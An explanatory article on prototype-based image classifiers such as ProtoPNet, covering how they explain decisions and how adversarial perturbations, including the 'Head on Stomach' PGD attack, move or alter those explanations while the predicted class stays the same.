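# How adversarial noise and image compression disturb the explanations of prototype-based image classifiers

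## How does a prototype-based classifier explain a decision?

A prototype-based image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to a class by comparing it with examples stored during training. An ordinary deep network passes the pixels through millions of learned weights, and a person who inspects those weights learns almost nothing about why the network classified a photograph as a sparrow. One response is to fit a post hoc explanation after training, such as a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output. Part-prototype networks are instead designed to make the final steps of the computation simple enough to serve as the explanation.

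A prototype is a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, that stands for a small piece of a training image, such as the head of one particular sparrow or the bars on its wing. The network classifies a new image by adding up how strongly its prototypes match parts of that image. The user sees the best matches in pairs, with part of the new image next to part of a training image. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first such network, the prototypical part network or ProtoPNet, which later authors usually date to its conference publication in 2019. The paper likens the network's reasoning to that of a radiologist who compares a suspected tumour with typical ones.

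Chen, Li and colleagues tested ProtoPNet mainly on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species that most later experiments with these networks also used. Closely related species often differ only in a detail of the head or the wing, so a classifier has to get the parts right. ProtoPNet trains on the species name alone, but the dataset also labels body parts, which lets researchers check afterwards whether a prototype has landed on a beak or a tail. The dataset also supplies a box around each bird and a fixed split into training and test images. *ProtoPNet*, the code package that accompanies the paper, uses both, and first crops each photograph to the bird.

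### One photograph through ProtoPNet

Chen and colleagues trace how their network classifies a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The photograph enters the network at 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and first passes through the backbone. The backbone is an ordinary convolutional network (a VGG, ResNet or DenseNet in their experiments) with two small extra layers on top. Its starting weights were learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The backbone outputs a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers between 0 and 1. The grid preserves the photograph's layout, so the upper left cell corresponds roughly to the upper left of the photograph. The space containing these vectors is called the latent space.

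The network has ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as the vector for a cell. The next layer measures the distance from each prototype to each of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity, which rises as the distance falls. This produces a 7 by 7 map of similarities for each prototype, called its activation map. The network passes on only the highest value in the map, as the prototype's similarity score. The score therefore measures how strongly a part is present somewhere in the image, and the part's position does not affect the class.

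For the woodpecker, a head prototype of the correct species scored 6.499, and its map peaked on the photographed bird's head. A wing prototype of the same species scored 4.392 and peaked on the wing. The last layer multiplies each of the 2,000 scores by a weight and adds the products into one total per species. A prototype's weight starts at 1 for its own species and at −0.5 for the others. A late stage of training then pushes the negative weights towards 0, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B". A softmax function turns the totals into probabilities, and the network predicts the species with the largest total.

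The conversion from distance to similarity is

s = log((d + 1)/(d + ε)),

where ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when a cell and a prototype coincide. Published accounts disagree about d. In the original paper it is the squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two vectors. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, print the same formula with the plain distance. The official code agrees with the original paper. A user of the PyTorch forum copied its distance function into the thread *Similarity or distance?*, and the function adds the squared length of the cell's vector to the squared length of the prototype, subtracts twice their product, and takes no square root. So d is the square, and the version without it is probably a slip of notation, since Hoffmann and colleagues otherwise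 reused the original setup.

The nearest cell scores highest whether or not the distance is squared, but the scores differ. With ε set at 0.0001 for illustration, a cell at distance 0.1 from a prototype scores 4.6 with the square and 2.4 without it. A perfect match scores 9.2 in both cases. With the square, the woodpecker's head match of 6.499 corresponds to a distance of about 0.04, and the wing match of 4.392 to about 0.11. Similarity falls steeply near zero distance, so moving from 0.04 to 0.11 lowers the score by about two points, whereas moving from 1.00 to 1.07 lowers it by less than 0.1. The best matches, which are the ones a user sees, therefore have the scores most sensitive to small shifts in the latent space.

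### How a vector becomes a picture

Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. The training objective includes the usual penalty for wrong answers and two other terms. One pulls at least one cell of each training image towards a prototype of the image's species, and the other pushes the cells away from the prototypes of other species. At this stage a prototype is still only a point in the latent space, with no image attached to it.

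The next stage, projection, links each prototype to part of a training photograph. The algorithm searches all training photographs of the prototype's species for the cell whose latent vector is nearest to the prototype, then replaces the prototype with that vector. The last stage readjusts the weights of the final layer and keeps everything else fixed.

Chen and colleagues proved that overwriting the 2,000 vectors does not harm the classifier under certain conditions. If projection moves the prototypes only a short way, the correct species' total falls by at most m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and no wrong species' total rises by more than that. The number of prototypes per species is m, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, governs how far the prototypes may move. A correct prediction therefore survives if its lead over the runner-up is at least twice this amount. With ten prototypes per species, the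 required lead always exceeds 13.8, more than double the score of the woodpecker's head match, so the theorem covers only predictions with a wide margin. It also assumes that the negative weights have reached exactly 0.

Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* that projection is indispensable. They say that without it, the nearest training patch may lie arbitrarily far from the prototype, and a picture of that patch explains nothing about the score. They were criticizing ProtoPFormer, an earlier model whose designers left projection out because it lowered accuracy.

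To turn a cell into a region of pixels, Chen and colleagues run the source photograph through the trained network, enlarge the prototype's 7 by 7 activation map to the size of the photograph, and draw the smallest rectangle that encloses every pixel whose value reaches the 95th percentile of that map. The user sees the content of this rectangle as the prototype. On the new photograph, a box marks the patch that the prototype activates most, and a coloured overlay shows the whole map.

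The percentile is calculated separately for each map, so in an image of 224 by 224 pixels the rule selects the top five per cent, about 2,500 pixels, whether the match is excellent or poor. Only the score shows how good the match is. The overlay also looks more precise than it is, because its smooth contours interpolate between 49 values.

### What its designers claimed

Chen and colleagues say their network differs from post hoc methods because its explanations "are actually used during classification". The similarity scores shown to the user are the same numbers that the last layer adds up, so no second model is needed to explain the decision. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, gives three reasons why ProtoPNet counts as inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect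 meaningful and representative parts of the data.

Anyone can confirm in the code that the classifier has a linear layer and relies exclusively on prototypes, but whether the prototypes are meaningful is an empirical question. Projection guarantees that each prototype comes from a real photograph, but a person who looks at the rectangle may still not recognise what the vector encodes. The backbone that produced the vector is as opaque as any other deep network, and it may produce similar vectors for image regions that look different to people. Chen and colleagues supported the claim that prototypes are meaningful with examples of sensible matches, and did not try to measure interpretability.

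On cropped bird images, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same backbone without prototypes (78.0 against 81.5 per cent with ResNet-152), and with VGG-19 it was almost three points higher. This result made the design much more appealing because it suggested that a readable final layer reduces accuracy only slightly.

### Later models

A complete explanation from ProtoPNet would list 2,000 scores with their weights. In practice, the user sees only the cited prototypes, which are the few that score highest or contribute most. Several later models were designed to shorten the list or change how the network computes a match.

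- **ProtoTree.** Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaced the weighted sum with a binary decision tree in which each node holds one prototype, owned by no species, and the strength of its match determines how much weight passes to either branch.
- **ProtoPool.** Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, let all species draw on a common pool of 202 prototypes, with an assignment learned in training, and scored each prototype by its highest similarity minus its average over the image, so that a prototype which matches everywhere scores low.
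- **TesNet.** This model, as Ma and colleagues describe it, compares vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, and its training objective encourages the prototypes of one species to stand at right angles to each other.
- **PIP-Net.** Nauta (2023), in *PIP-Net*, used a sparse scoring sheet on which the presence of a part adds evidence for a class, allowed the model to abstain on unfamiliar images, and trained it on two differently altered views of each image.
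- **ProtoViT.** Ma and colleagues took a vision transformer as backbone, a type of network that cuts the image into square patches and relates them to one another, and built each prototype from several smaller pieces that match neighbouring patches separately by cosine similarity.

Moffett, Willard and colleagues have since replaced the distance in the original design, ProtoPNet, with an angular measure. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, they report that this change makes ProtoPNet much less sensitive to its training settings. Because models measure similarity differently, their scores are not directly comparable. For example, ProtoPNet's woodpecker head scored above 6 under the distance-based measure, while a cosine cannot exceed 1.

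### Adversarial perturbations and projected gradient descent

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels of an image, computed to produce a chosen effect in a network. Its pixel changes all contribute to that effect, whereas random noise of the same size raises some of the network's internal values and lowers others, and much of this cancels out.

Researchers usually define a "small" perturbation by the largest change to any single colour value, called the L∞ norm of the perturbation. Hoffmann and colleagues limit this to 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so none may change by more than 8, about three per cent of the range. Any number of values may change, however. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and a perturbation that changes every one by 8 is still within the limit. The effects of these changes add up, even though each is negligible alone.

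The standard way to find such a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works as follows.

1. Choose a quantity L to increase. It can be the score of a wrong class, or any other number that the network computes on the way, such as the similarity between one prototype and one cell.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the pixels. For each colour value, the gradient gives the direction in which a slight change would raise L. The calculation is the one that training uses to adjust the weights, except that here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.
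3. Move every colour value by a fixed small step in the direction that raises L.
4. Where the total change to a value now exceeds the limit, cut it back to the limit. Cut back any value that has left the valid colour range too.
5. Return to the second step with the altered image, and repeat for a set number of rounds.

Each round replaces the current image x with clip(x + a · sign(∇L(x))), where a is the step size and "clip" is the cutting back in step 4. The method is called "projected" because of this clipping, which is unrelated to the projection of prototypes onto training patches.

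Hoffmann and colleagues ran 40 rounds with steps of 2/255. A value that moves in the same direction every time reaches the limit after four rounds. The later rounds are still useful because a deep network is far from linear, so the gradient changes as the image is altered, and many values have to reverse direction before L stops rising. The fast gradient sign method, a related attack, needs less computation because it takes a single large step. Neither method is sure to find the best perturbation within the limit, so a failed attack does not prove that an image is safe.

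Hoffmann and colleagues chose L to move a prototype's best match to a different part of the bird, whereas most attackers choose it to make the network misclassify the image. They counted only photographs that the network still classified correctly.

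## How can the explanation change when the predicted class does not?

ProtoPNet predicts the species with the highest total, so very different sets of similarity scores can lead to the same prediction. A perturbation can therefore change the similarity scores, and the explanation with them, without changing the predicted species.

Four properties of an explanation can change in this way, together or separately:

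- the ranking, meaning which prototypes score highest and so which training patches the user sees as reasons;
- the location, meaning the cell where a prototype matches best and so the place of the box on the photograph;
- the score, meaning how strongly a prototype matches, even if it keeps its rank and its place;
- the dependence, meaning which pixels of the photograph the score responds to.

A user can see the first three on the screen, but not dependence, because a cell of the feature grid also takes in pixels from outside the displayed rectangle. An edit to the background can therefore raise the score of a "head" match while the box stays on the head. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a model that prevents this by design. The model divides the object into parts and compares each part, and each pair of parts, with prototypes of every class. Each term in a class total depends only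 on the patches credited to it, so an edit outside a part cannot affect that part's term. The ranking and the scores can still change.

### How the class total can hide a change

Suppose a classifier distinguishes two species, A and B, and has a head, a wing and a tail prototype for each. Each prototype has weight 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the other. Noise changes the scores of A's prototypes but not B's.

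| | Head | Wing | Tail | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean photograph | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| A, after noise | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| B, both times | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Before and after the noise, the total for A is 7.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 5.5 and the total for B is 3.0 − 0.5 × 7.0 = −0.5, so the softmax gives A a probability of 99.8 per cent in both cases. But the main reason for the decision has moved from the head to the tail, and someone monitoring only the probabilities would not notice this change.

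The losses and gains cancel exactly in this example, but they don't have to for the label to stay the same. A stays ahead as long as its own three scores add up to more than 3.0, so its head score could fall from 4.0 to 0.1 even if the other two did not rise. A full ProtoPNet has 2,000 scores and only 200 totals, so the scores could change in at least 1,800 independent directions without altering any total. Some of these changes may be impossible to produce with any photograph, and the count does not measure how much the pixels would have to change, which depends on the backbone.

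Having ten prototypes per species also creates redundancy. Chen and colleagues found that the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay all showed wings, and the three nearest to a photograph of a cardinal all showed heads. If one of several such prototypes loses its match, the others still support the species. *Beyond Patches* (2025) measures how much accuracy a model loses when its most important concepts are excluded from the decision. The loss tended to be larger in models with fewer prototypes. On bird photographs, it was 4.9 per cent in one version of the model and 55.6 per cent after a module that extracts a sparse set of concepts was added. The first version's most important concepts could therefore disappear with little effect on the predicted class.

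### Steep scores and sudden jumps

ProtoPNet's similarity formula is steepest for close matches, as these values for ε = 0.0001 show:

| Squared distance d | Distance | Score | Score lost if the distance grows by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 4.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 2.4 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.01 |

The same small shift lowers the similarity score of a close match almost twenty times as much as that of a distant one. In the example of species A, the head's score falls from 4.0 to 1.5 when its distance increases from 0.14 to 0.54, and the tail's score rises from 1.0 to 3.5 when its distance decreases from 0.76 to 0.18. By comparison, the greatest possible distance between two vectors of 128 numbers between 0 and 1 is 11.3. Trained vectors probably occupy only a small part of that space, so the shifts are probably larger relative to the distances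 between them than this comparison suggests.

The steepness of the curve exaggerates differences among close matches and lets a few of them dominate a species' total. One new close match can then make up for the loss of another, as the tail does for the head. The steepness does not reorder the prototypes, because the same formula applies to all of them and the prototype with the nearest cell always scores highest.

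The location of a prototype's best match can change more abruptly than any score. Suppose a head prototype has a similarity of 3.10 to a cell on the bird's head and 3.00 to a cell on its belly, three rows further down. Noise changes these values to 2.98 and 3.05. The prototype's score falls by only 0.05, but the best match moves three cells, or 96 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels high. The position can jump even though the maximum of several smoothly varying numbers varies continuously. Only the 0.05 drop affects the class total. The jump happens more easily when the gap between the best cell and the runner-up is smaller. Similarly, any guarantee that two prototypes keep their order would have to start from the gap between their scores.

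### Must the network and the user agree on what is similar?

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet can be interpretable only if its notion of similarity matches a human one. They start from Gilpin and colleagues' definition of an interpretable system as one that describes itself simply enough for a person to understand, in vocabulary that means something to the user. They add that the description must be credible, meaning that it matches the model's internal reasoning.

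1. ProtoPNet explains a decision by showing a patch of the new image next to a patch of a training image and calling the two similar.
2. This is meaningful to a person only if the person finds the two patches similar for the same reasons.
3. If the reasons differ, the person has to make sense of the latent vectors, since the network's similarity score is computed from them.
4. The latent vectors come out of a convolutional backbone, and people cannot interpret them.
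5. So ProtoPNet is interpretable only if two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a human.

Hoffmann and colleagues call the condition in the last step Equivalence 1. They test one direction with invisible perturbations and the other with JPEG compression.

The second premise concerns reasons, but the conclusion concerns only verdicts. People and networks that shared their reasons would normally reach the same verdicts, so agreement on verdicts is plausibly necessary for shared reasons, but it is not sufficient. A person may match two red heads by their shape while the network matches them by their colour, and as *This looks like what?* points out, the similarity score does not show which of the two mattered. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) give a more extreme case in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, using handwritten digits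 and a network that can decode its prototypes into pictures. In a task with two classes, the network predicted accurately and produced pictures that looked like a 0, while its internal mechanism was closer to that of the class "1".

Full equivalence is also too strong as a necessary condition, at least in requiring the network to find similar whatever a human finds similar. Chen and colleagues show a clay-coloured sparrow whose head scores 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against that of a Brewer's sparrow. Many laypeople would call all three heads alike, but a network that did the same would be useless for telling sparrows apart. An ornithologist might well agree with the network's scores, so the condition has to specify whose judgement the network should match.

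The second premise is also disputable, because a user who has looked at hundreds of matches might learn what the network treats as similar without reading a latent vector, much as people learn to use an instrument that responds to things they cannot perceive. But this learning requires the network's similarity measure to be stable. If an imperceptible change to the photograph can alter a match, experience with earlier photographs is a poor guide to the next one.

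Two weaker conditions seem to be enough for an explanation. The intended user should also see a similarity between the patches that the network scores as similar, and should get nearly the same explanation for two versions of a photograph that the user cannot tell apart. A network could meet both conditions and still distinguish sparrows better than its user does. The experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues remain relevant under these conditions because their perturbations and compression artefacts are barely visible or invisible to people.

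The first of these conditions can fail badly. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of a ProtoViT with patches from photographs of cars, and the model still classified bird species with 85 per cent accuracy. This shows that a high similarity score and a correct class together do not guarantee that a prototype visibly resembles the image. The result does not measure sensitivity to noise, because they altered the model rather than the input photographs.

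An equivalence between what the model treats as similar and what people see as similar also ignores that resemblance comes in degrees. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) compares each input with its selected prototypes using LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic measures that stand in for human judgements of visual similarity. Its model improved on the best earlier one by an average of 17 per cent over five datasets. This test is more practical than full equivalence, but a model with a good average can still match a few photographs to absurd prototypes, which is enough for an attacker.

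### A faithful explanation can be incomprehensible

In the example of species A, the changed explanation is correct. The tail contributed most after the noise, so an explanation that still ranked the head first would have been false. The fault must therefore lie in the features that the backbone computes.

Attribution methods assign each part of an input a share of the responsibility for the output. Researchers often call such a method unreliable if its scores change between two similar inputs with the same predicted label. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that the model may have reasoned differently about the two inputs. A shared label is weak evidence that the reasoning was the same, since even random guessing would produce matching labels half the time in a task with two classes.

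They tested the objection on a two-stage text classifier. The first stage selects some of the words, and the second receives only those words when it predicts the label, so a different selection means that the prediction rests on different information. The researchers then replaced words with near-synonyms, looking for versions that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. On film reviews, they found a version with the same label but no overlap between the old and new selections for 31.8 per cent of the samples when they replaced 10 per cent of the words, and for 50.5 per cent when they replaced 20 per cent.

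This defence suits ProtoPNet especially well because the network's last layer adds up the similarity scores. It also separates two qualities that people often call "interpretable". An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports how the network reached its decision, and comprehensible if a person can follow why the things it cites should count as evidence. If ProtoPNet matches a head prototype to a bird's belly and reports the true score, the explanation is faithful about the score but incomprehensible to the user. An explanation can also be comprehensible but unfaithful, such as a picture of two matching heads when the score depended on the background.

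The claim to faithfulness holds for the complete list of scores and weights, but not for the few cited prototypes. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the short list can omit, using an invented classifier for two kinds of penguin. In one image, a "royal beak" prototype scores 8, more than any other, and the royal penguin wins by 115 points to 47. In another image, the beak still scores 8 and is still the top reason, but two emperor penguin prototypes have risen from 1 and 3 to 6 and 7, and the emperor penguin wins by 137 to 115. The explanation stays the same while the class changes, which is the reverse of the problem with species A.

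Soria and colleagues also calculated how many of the highest scores are needed to guarantee the predicted class, whatever the lower scores are. The average on CUB-200-2011 was 239. Their calculation allows for combinations of scores that may never occur in a real photograph, so fewer may be needed in practice, but the ten highest scores were usually not enough to guarantee the class.

The reply is therefore right about where the fault lies, but it does not fix the fault. A doctor who relies on a highlighted region to decide where to take a biopsy gains little from learning that the network really did switch to another region after an invisible change in the scan.

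### The older attacks on heat maps

Post hoc explanations can also change while the predicted class stays the same, and researchers found this before anyone looked for it in prototypes. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) perturbed 512 correctly classified photographs and changed the heat maps of important pixels without changing the labels. Even random changes of 8 colour levels left an average overlap of less than 30 per cent between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after, and targeted changes altered the heat maps considerably more.

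Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment with influence functions is closer to the prototype case, because influence functions also explain a decision through training images. An influence function estimates which training images most affected how well the network handles a given test image. On a task of telling roses from sunflowers, a perturbation of at most 8 levels left only two of the five most influential images in the top five, on average. In one case the network became more confident that the image showed a sunflower, while the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses. They also anticipated the reply about faithfulness, arguing that the heat map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs and that the network itself is fragile.

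Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new heat map in advance. They altered the image to minimise the difference between its heat map and an arbitrary target, plus a penalty for any change in the network's output. A photograph of a dog could be given the heat map of a cat. The attack worked on six explanation methods without changing any classification.

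Research has traced the weakness of gradient-based maps to curvature. Such a map shows the direction in pixel space in which the class score rises fastest, which is perpendicular to the surface on which the score stays constant. Where that surface bends sharply, a small step along it changes this direction a lot without changing the score. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same for every input. Prototype explanations can change even without curvature in the final layer, as the example of species A shows, because they list the terms of a sum and many sets of terms have the same sum.

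Dombrowski and colleagues made heat maps much harder to manipulate by computing them on a smoothed copy of the network, while the original network still made the predictions. ProtoPNet does not allow this separation because its similarity scores are part of the classification. Anyone who smooths them either changes the classifier or shows the user scores that the classifier did not use.

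## Can an invisible perturbation make the network find a bird's head on its stomach?

Hoffmann and colleagues called this experiment Head on Stomach. They took a test photograph that the network classified correctly and picked a prototype that strongly matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then altered the pixels invisibly until the same prototype matched a different part of the bird better. If this works, the network can score two patches as highly similar when no person would, which contradicts one half of Equivalence 1.

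### What the attack maximises

Let s_c(x) be the similarity between the chosen prototype and cell c of the feature grid for photograph x. Let S be the cells where the prototype matches best on the clean photograph, and T the cells to which the attacker wants to move the match. The attack increases

L(x) = (mean of s_c(x) over the cells in T) − (mean of s_c(x) over the cells in S).

The full problem is to find a perturbation δ that makes L(x + δ) as large as possible while changing no colour value by more than 8/255.

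Suppose a head prototype has a similarity of 5.0 to the cell on the head and 0.5 to a cell on the stomach, so L is −4.5. After the attack, the similarity is 1.0 for the head and 5.5 for the stomach, so L is 4.5. The box has moved to the stomach, and the prototype's similarity score has risen from 5.0 to 5.5, which adds half a point to the species' score.

L has no term for the class, but its two terms together help to preserve it. If the attacker only weakened the true match, the prototype's score would fall to that of the runner-up cell and the correct species would lose points. The strong false match makes up for those points.

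With ε = 0.0001 in the similarity formula, the head's similarity of 5.0 corresponds to a distance of 0.08 from the prototype, and the stomach's similarity of 0.5 to a distance of 1.24. At those distances, a small movement of the head's vector changes L almost forty times as much as an equal movement of the stomach's vector. Where a pixel influences both cells, the first rounds of the attack therefore probably push the head's vector away from the prototype more than they pull the stomach's vector towards it. This reverses once the stomach's vector comes close to the prototype.

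After the attack, the stomach can match the stored head vector more closely than the bird's real head does. The real head only resembles the head in the training photograph, whereas the attack moves the stomach's vector directly towards the stored one. The attacker also has many more values to adjust than to match, because each grid cell corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values, while its vector has 128 or 256 entries.

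Hoffmann and colleagues solved the problem with 40 steps of PGD, adding noise only to the patches relevant to the similarity scores. They trained three ProtoPNets on CUB-200-2011 with the original settings, using ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 as backbones. The networks classified 75.8, 79.6 and 76.4 per cent of the test photographs correctly, respectively. The first two results were about as expected. The third was a little below the published figure, probably because the original ProtoPNet used a slightly different VGG-19.

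### The examples and the success rates

Hoffmann and colleagues show one example for each backbone and several more in an appendix. In one example, a head prototype matches the head of a bird of its own species in the clean photograph. After the perturbation, it matches the stomach, with a higher score than it had on the head. The researchers call the scores on the perturbed photographs remarkably high. They describe any score of 4 or more as very high for these networks, and the woodpecker's genuine wing match scored roughly 4. The networks still classified all the perturbed photographs correctly.

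These are successful cases that the researchers selected, so they prove that such perturbations exist but not that they are common. For that, Hoffmann and colleagues ran a second test on 200 randomly chosen photographs that the network classified correctly. They attacked the five prototypes with the highest scores on each photograph, one after another. The attack succeeded on 99.5 per cent of the photographs with ResNet-18 and on 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34. (They give no rate for VGG-19. Adversarial training lowered both rates without removing the problem.)

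The rule for counting a success was lenient in several ways.

- One success among the five prototypes was enough. If exactly one attack worked on each photograph counted as a success, only about 19 or 20 per cent of the individual attacks worked. If all five worked each time, the share was as high as the published rates. The results are compatible with anything in between.
- Any other patch counted as a wrong place. A head prototype that slipped one cell, from the crown to the neck, counted as much as one that landed on the stomach.
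- The new patch only had to score higher than the old one. Since the attack also lowers the old score, both could end up low, and the prototype could then drop out of the short list that the user sees.
- The researchers attacked each prototype separately. A success therefore shows that one of the five boxes moved, and says nothing about the other four.

Hoffmann and colleagues also report no comparison with random noise of the same size. Some of the successes may come from prototypes that already had two almost equally good matches, which a much cruder disturbance could have swapped. The rates still show that, for nearly every photograph, an attacker could displace at least one of the five strongest matches, and the examples show that a match can move to an absurd place and score high there.

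### Did the class stay the same in all 200 cases?

In the main experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified correctly both before and after the attack. For the second test, they required a correct classification before the attack but mention no check afterwards. They say in the same appendix that their attack does not have the problem of misclassification, so the class probably stayed the same in most of the 200 cases. Still, the figures of 99.5 and 93.0 per cent are the rates at which a match moved, whether or not the class stayed the same.

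The five attacked prototypes were the highest-scoring of all 2,000, and some may have belonged to other species. Strengthening a match with another species' prototype adds points to that species' total, which could change the prediction.

A perturbation of the same size could also change the predicted species. When Hoffmann and colleagues aimed PGD at the prediction, with the same limit and only 10 rounds, the accuracy of both networks fell to 0.0 per cent. The predicted class stayed the same under the Head on Stomach attack because that attack did not target it.

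*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023), a guide to testing such models, defines stability as getting the same explanation for a slightly perturbed input when the model's classification stays the same. By that definition, a success rate should leave out every photograph whose predicted class changed. Otherwise it also counts explanations that ought to differ because they explain a new decision.

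### An earlier attack that penalised a change of class

Two years before Head on Stomach, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, included the class in the objective itself. They attacked PrototypeDL, an earlier network by some of ProtoPNet's designers that compares a whole image with whole-image prototypes. It has no boxes to displace, so the attack targets the ranking of the prototypes. Zheng and colleagues trained it on handwritten digits with 15 prototypes and used PGD to increase

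D − λR − ξC,

where D is an average distance from the image to the prototypes of the correct digit, R is the same average for all other prototypes, and C is the usual penalty for a wrong classification. The constants λ and ξ set the weight of each term. A further term stops all the distances from growing large together. The attack pushes the image away from the right prototypes and towards the wrong ones, and loses points if the predicted digit becomes less certain.

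Zheng and colleagues print the distances for five digits. A smaller distance means a closer match.

| Image | Nearest prototype of the correct digit, before | The same, after | Nearest prototype of another digit, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 (a 0) |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.58 (a 2) |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.76 (a 0) |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.51 (a 0) |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.06 (a 1) |

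In the first four cases, the network still predicts the right digit, but the prototype nearest to the image shows a wrong one. A user would read, for example, that the image is a 2 because it looks like a 0. The perturbed 7 is still nearest to a 7, though by a much smaller margin than before. Over the whole test set, the distances to the correct digit's prototypes and to those of the closest other digit became almost indistinguishable. The predictions can still be correct because the last layer combines all 15 distances.

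Zheng and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3, which on the usual scale from 0 to 1 is almost ten times the 8/255 used in the bird experiment. A change of that size is generally visible, even if the digit remains legible.

Their diagnosis also applies to ProtoPNet. The designers of self-explaining networks required the coefficients linking concepts to the output to vary little between similar inputs. PrototypeDL and a trained ProtoPNet meet this requirement perfectly because their coefficients are the same for every input. But the attack exploits the earlier step from pixels to distances, which the requirement does not cover.

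A penalty such as C discourages a change of class but does not rule it out, so researchers still have to check each result. Adding the same penalty to the Head on Stomach objective would be simple and would make the attack's success rate easier to interpret.

### Attacks on newer prototype models

Researchers have since attacked several newer models, though not always under the same constraints. Ma and colleagues tested their transformer-based ProtoViT with a gradient-based attack from an existing benchmark. They report that the location of ProtoViT's matches changed by 21.7 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent for ProtoPNet, and that ProtoViT's accuracy fell from 85.4 to 82.8 per cent. The small loss of accuracy suggests that most photographs kept their predicted class, but the benchmark did not require them to.

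Baniecki and Biecek changed ProtoViT's explanations much more thoroughly by altering the model. In one experiment, they replaced the stored prototypes with the closest latent vectors they could find among patches of car photographs, then readjusted the last layer's weights. Accuracy on birds fell from 87.2 to 85.7 per cent with one transformer backbone, from 86.1 to 83.6 with a second, and from 84.5 to 77.8 with the smallest. The altered model classified a least auklet mainly by its eye's resemblance to a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Head on Stomach requires only a change to the photograph, but this attack requires permission to rewrite the model, so the threat would come from whoever supplies it.

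PIP-Net has no projection stage, so Baniecki and Biecek could not overwrite its prototypes in the same way. Instead, they gave it a backdoor by training it further on medical images that carried a small pattern in one corner and had the opposite label. An extra term in the training objective kept the latent vectors of each marked image close to those of the unmarked original. The attack worked best on photographs of skin lesions, where the pattern reversed 91.0 per cent of the predictions and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.1 points. On average, the explanations of marked images were only about 1.3 times as far from the originals as those of unmarked images.

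This is the reverse of Head on Stomach, because the class changes while the displayed explanation stays almost the same. PIP-Net computes its class from the prototype scores, so at least one score must differ between the marked and unmarked images. The difference is too small, or too far down the list, for a user to notice in the heat maps.

Two experiments outside photography come closer to the original attack. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) describes attacks on AudioProtoPNet, a version of ProtoPNet that identifies birds from recordings. The attacks pushed the latent representation of a recording towards a randomly chosen prototype. At perturbation limits of 0.05 and above, the ordinarily trained model's score for robust classification fell below 0.38, while its score for the stability of the latent representation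 still reached as high as 0.79. Because the attacks badly damaged the predictions, we can't tell from this result how far the explanation moves when the predicted class stays the same.

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) presents XSEC, a prototype-based model for security data, and adapts an existing attack to change XSEC's explanation as much as possible while keeping the prediction the same. The explanations changed, but less than those of LIME, a common post hoc method. This is a point in favour of self-explaining designs, although we can infer little from security data about whether a prototype for a bird's head would stay on the head.

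### What the attacker has to know

Head on Stomach requires the gradient of an internal similarity with respect to the pixels, so the attacker must have the backbone's weights and the prototype vectors, which researchers call white-box access. Anyone who downloads a published model has this access, but someone who can only send photographs to a company's server does not. The attacker must also compute a new perturbation for each photograph and each prototype.

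An attacker needs the network's weights to find the perturbation. This requirement reduces the threat from deliberate attacks more than it weakens the criticism of ProtoPNet's explanations, because the perturbed photograph is an ordinary image file, and the network will locate the bird's head on its stomach no matter who submits it.

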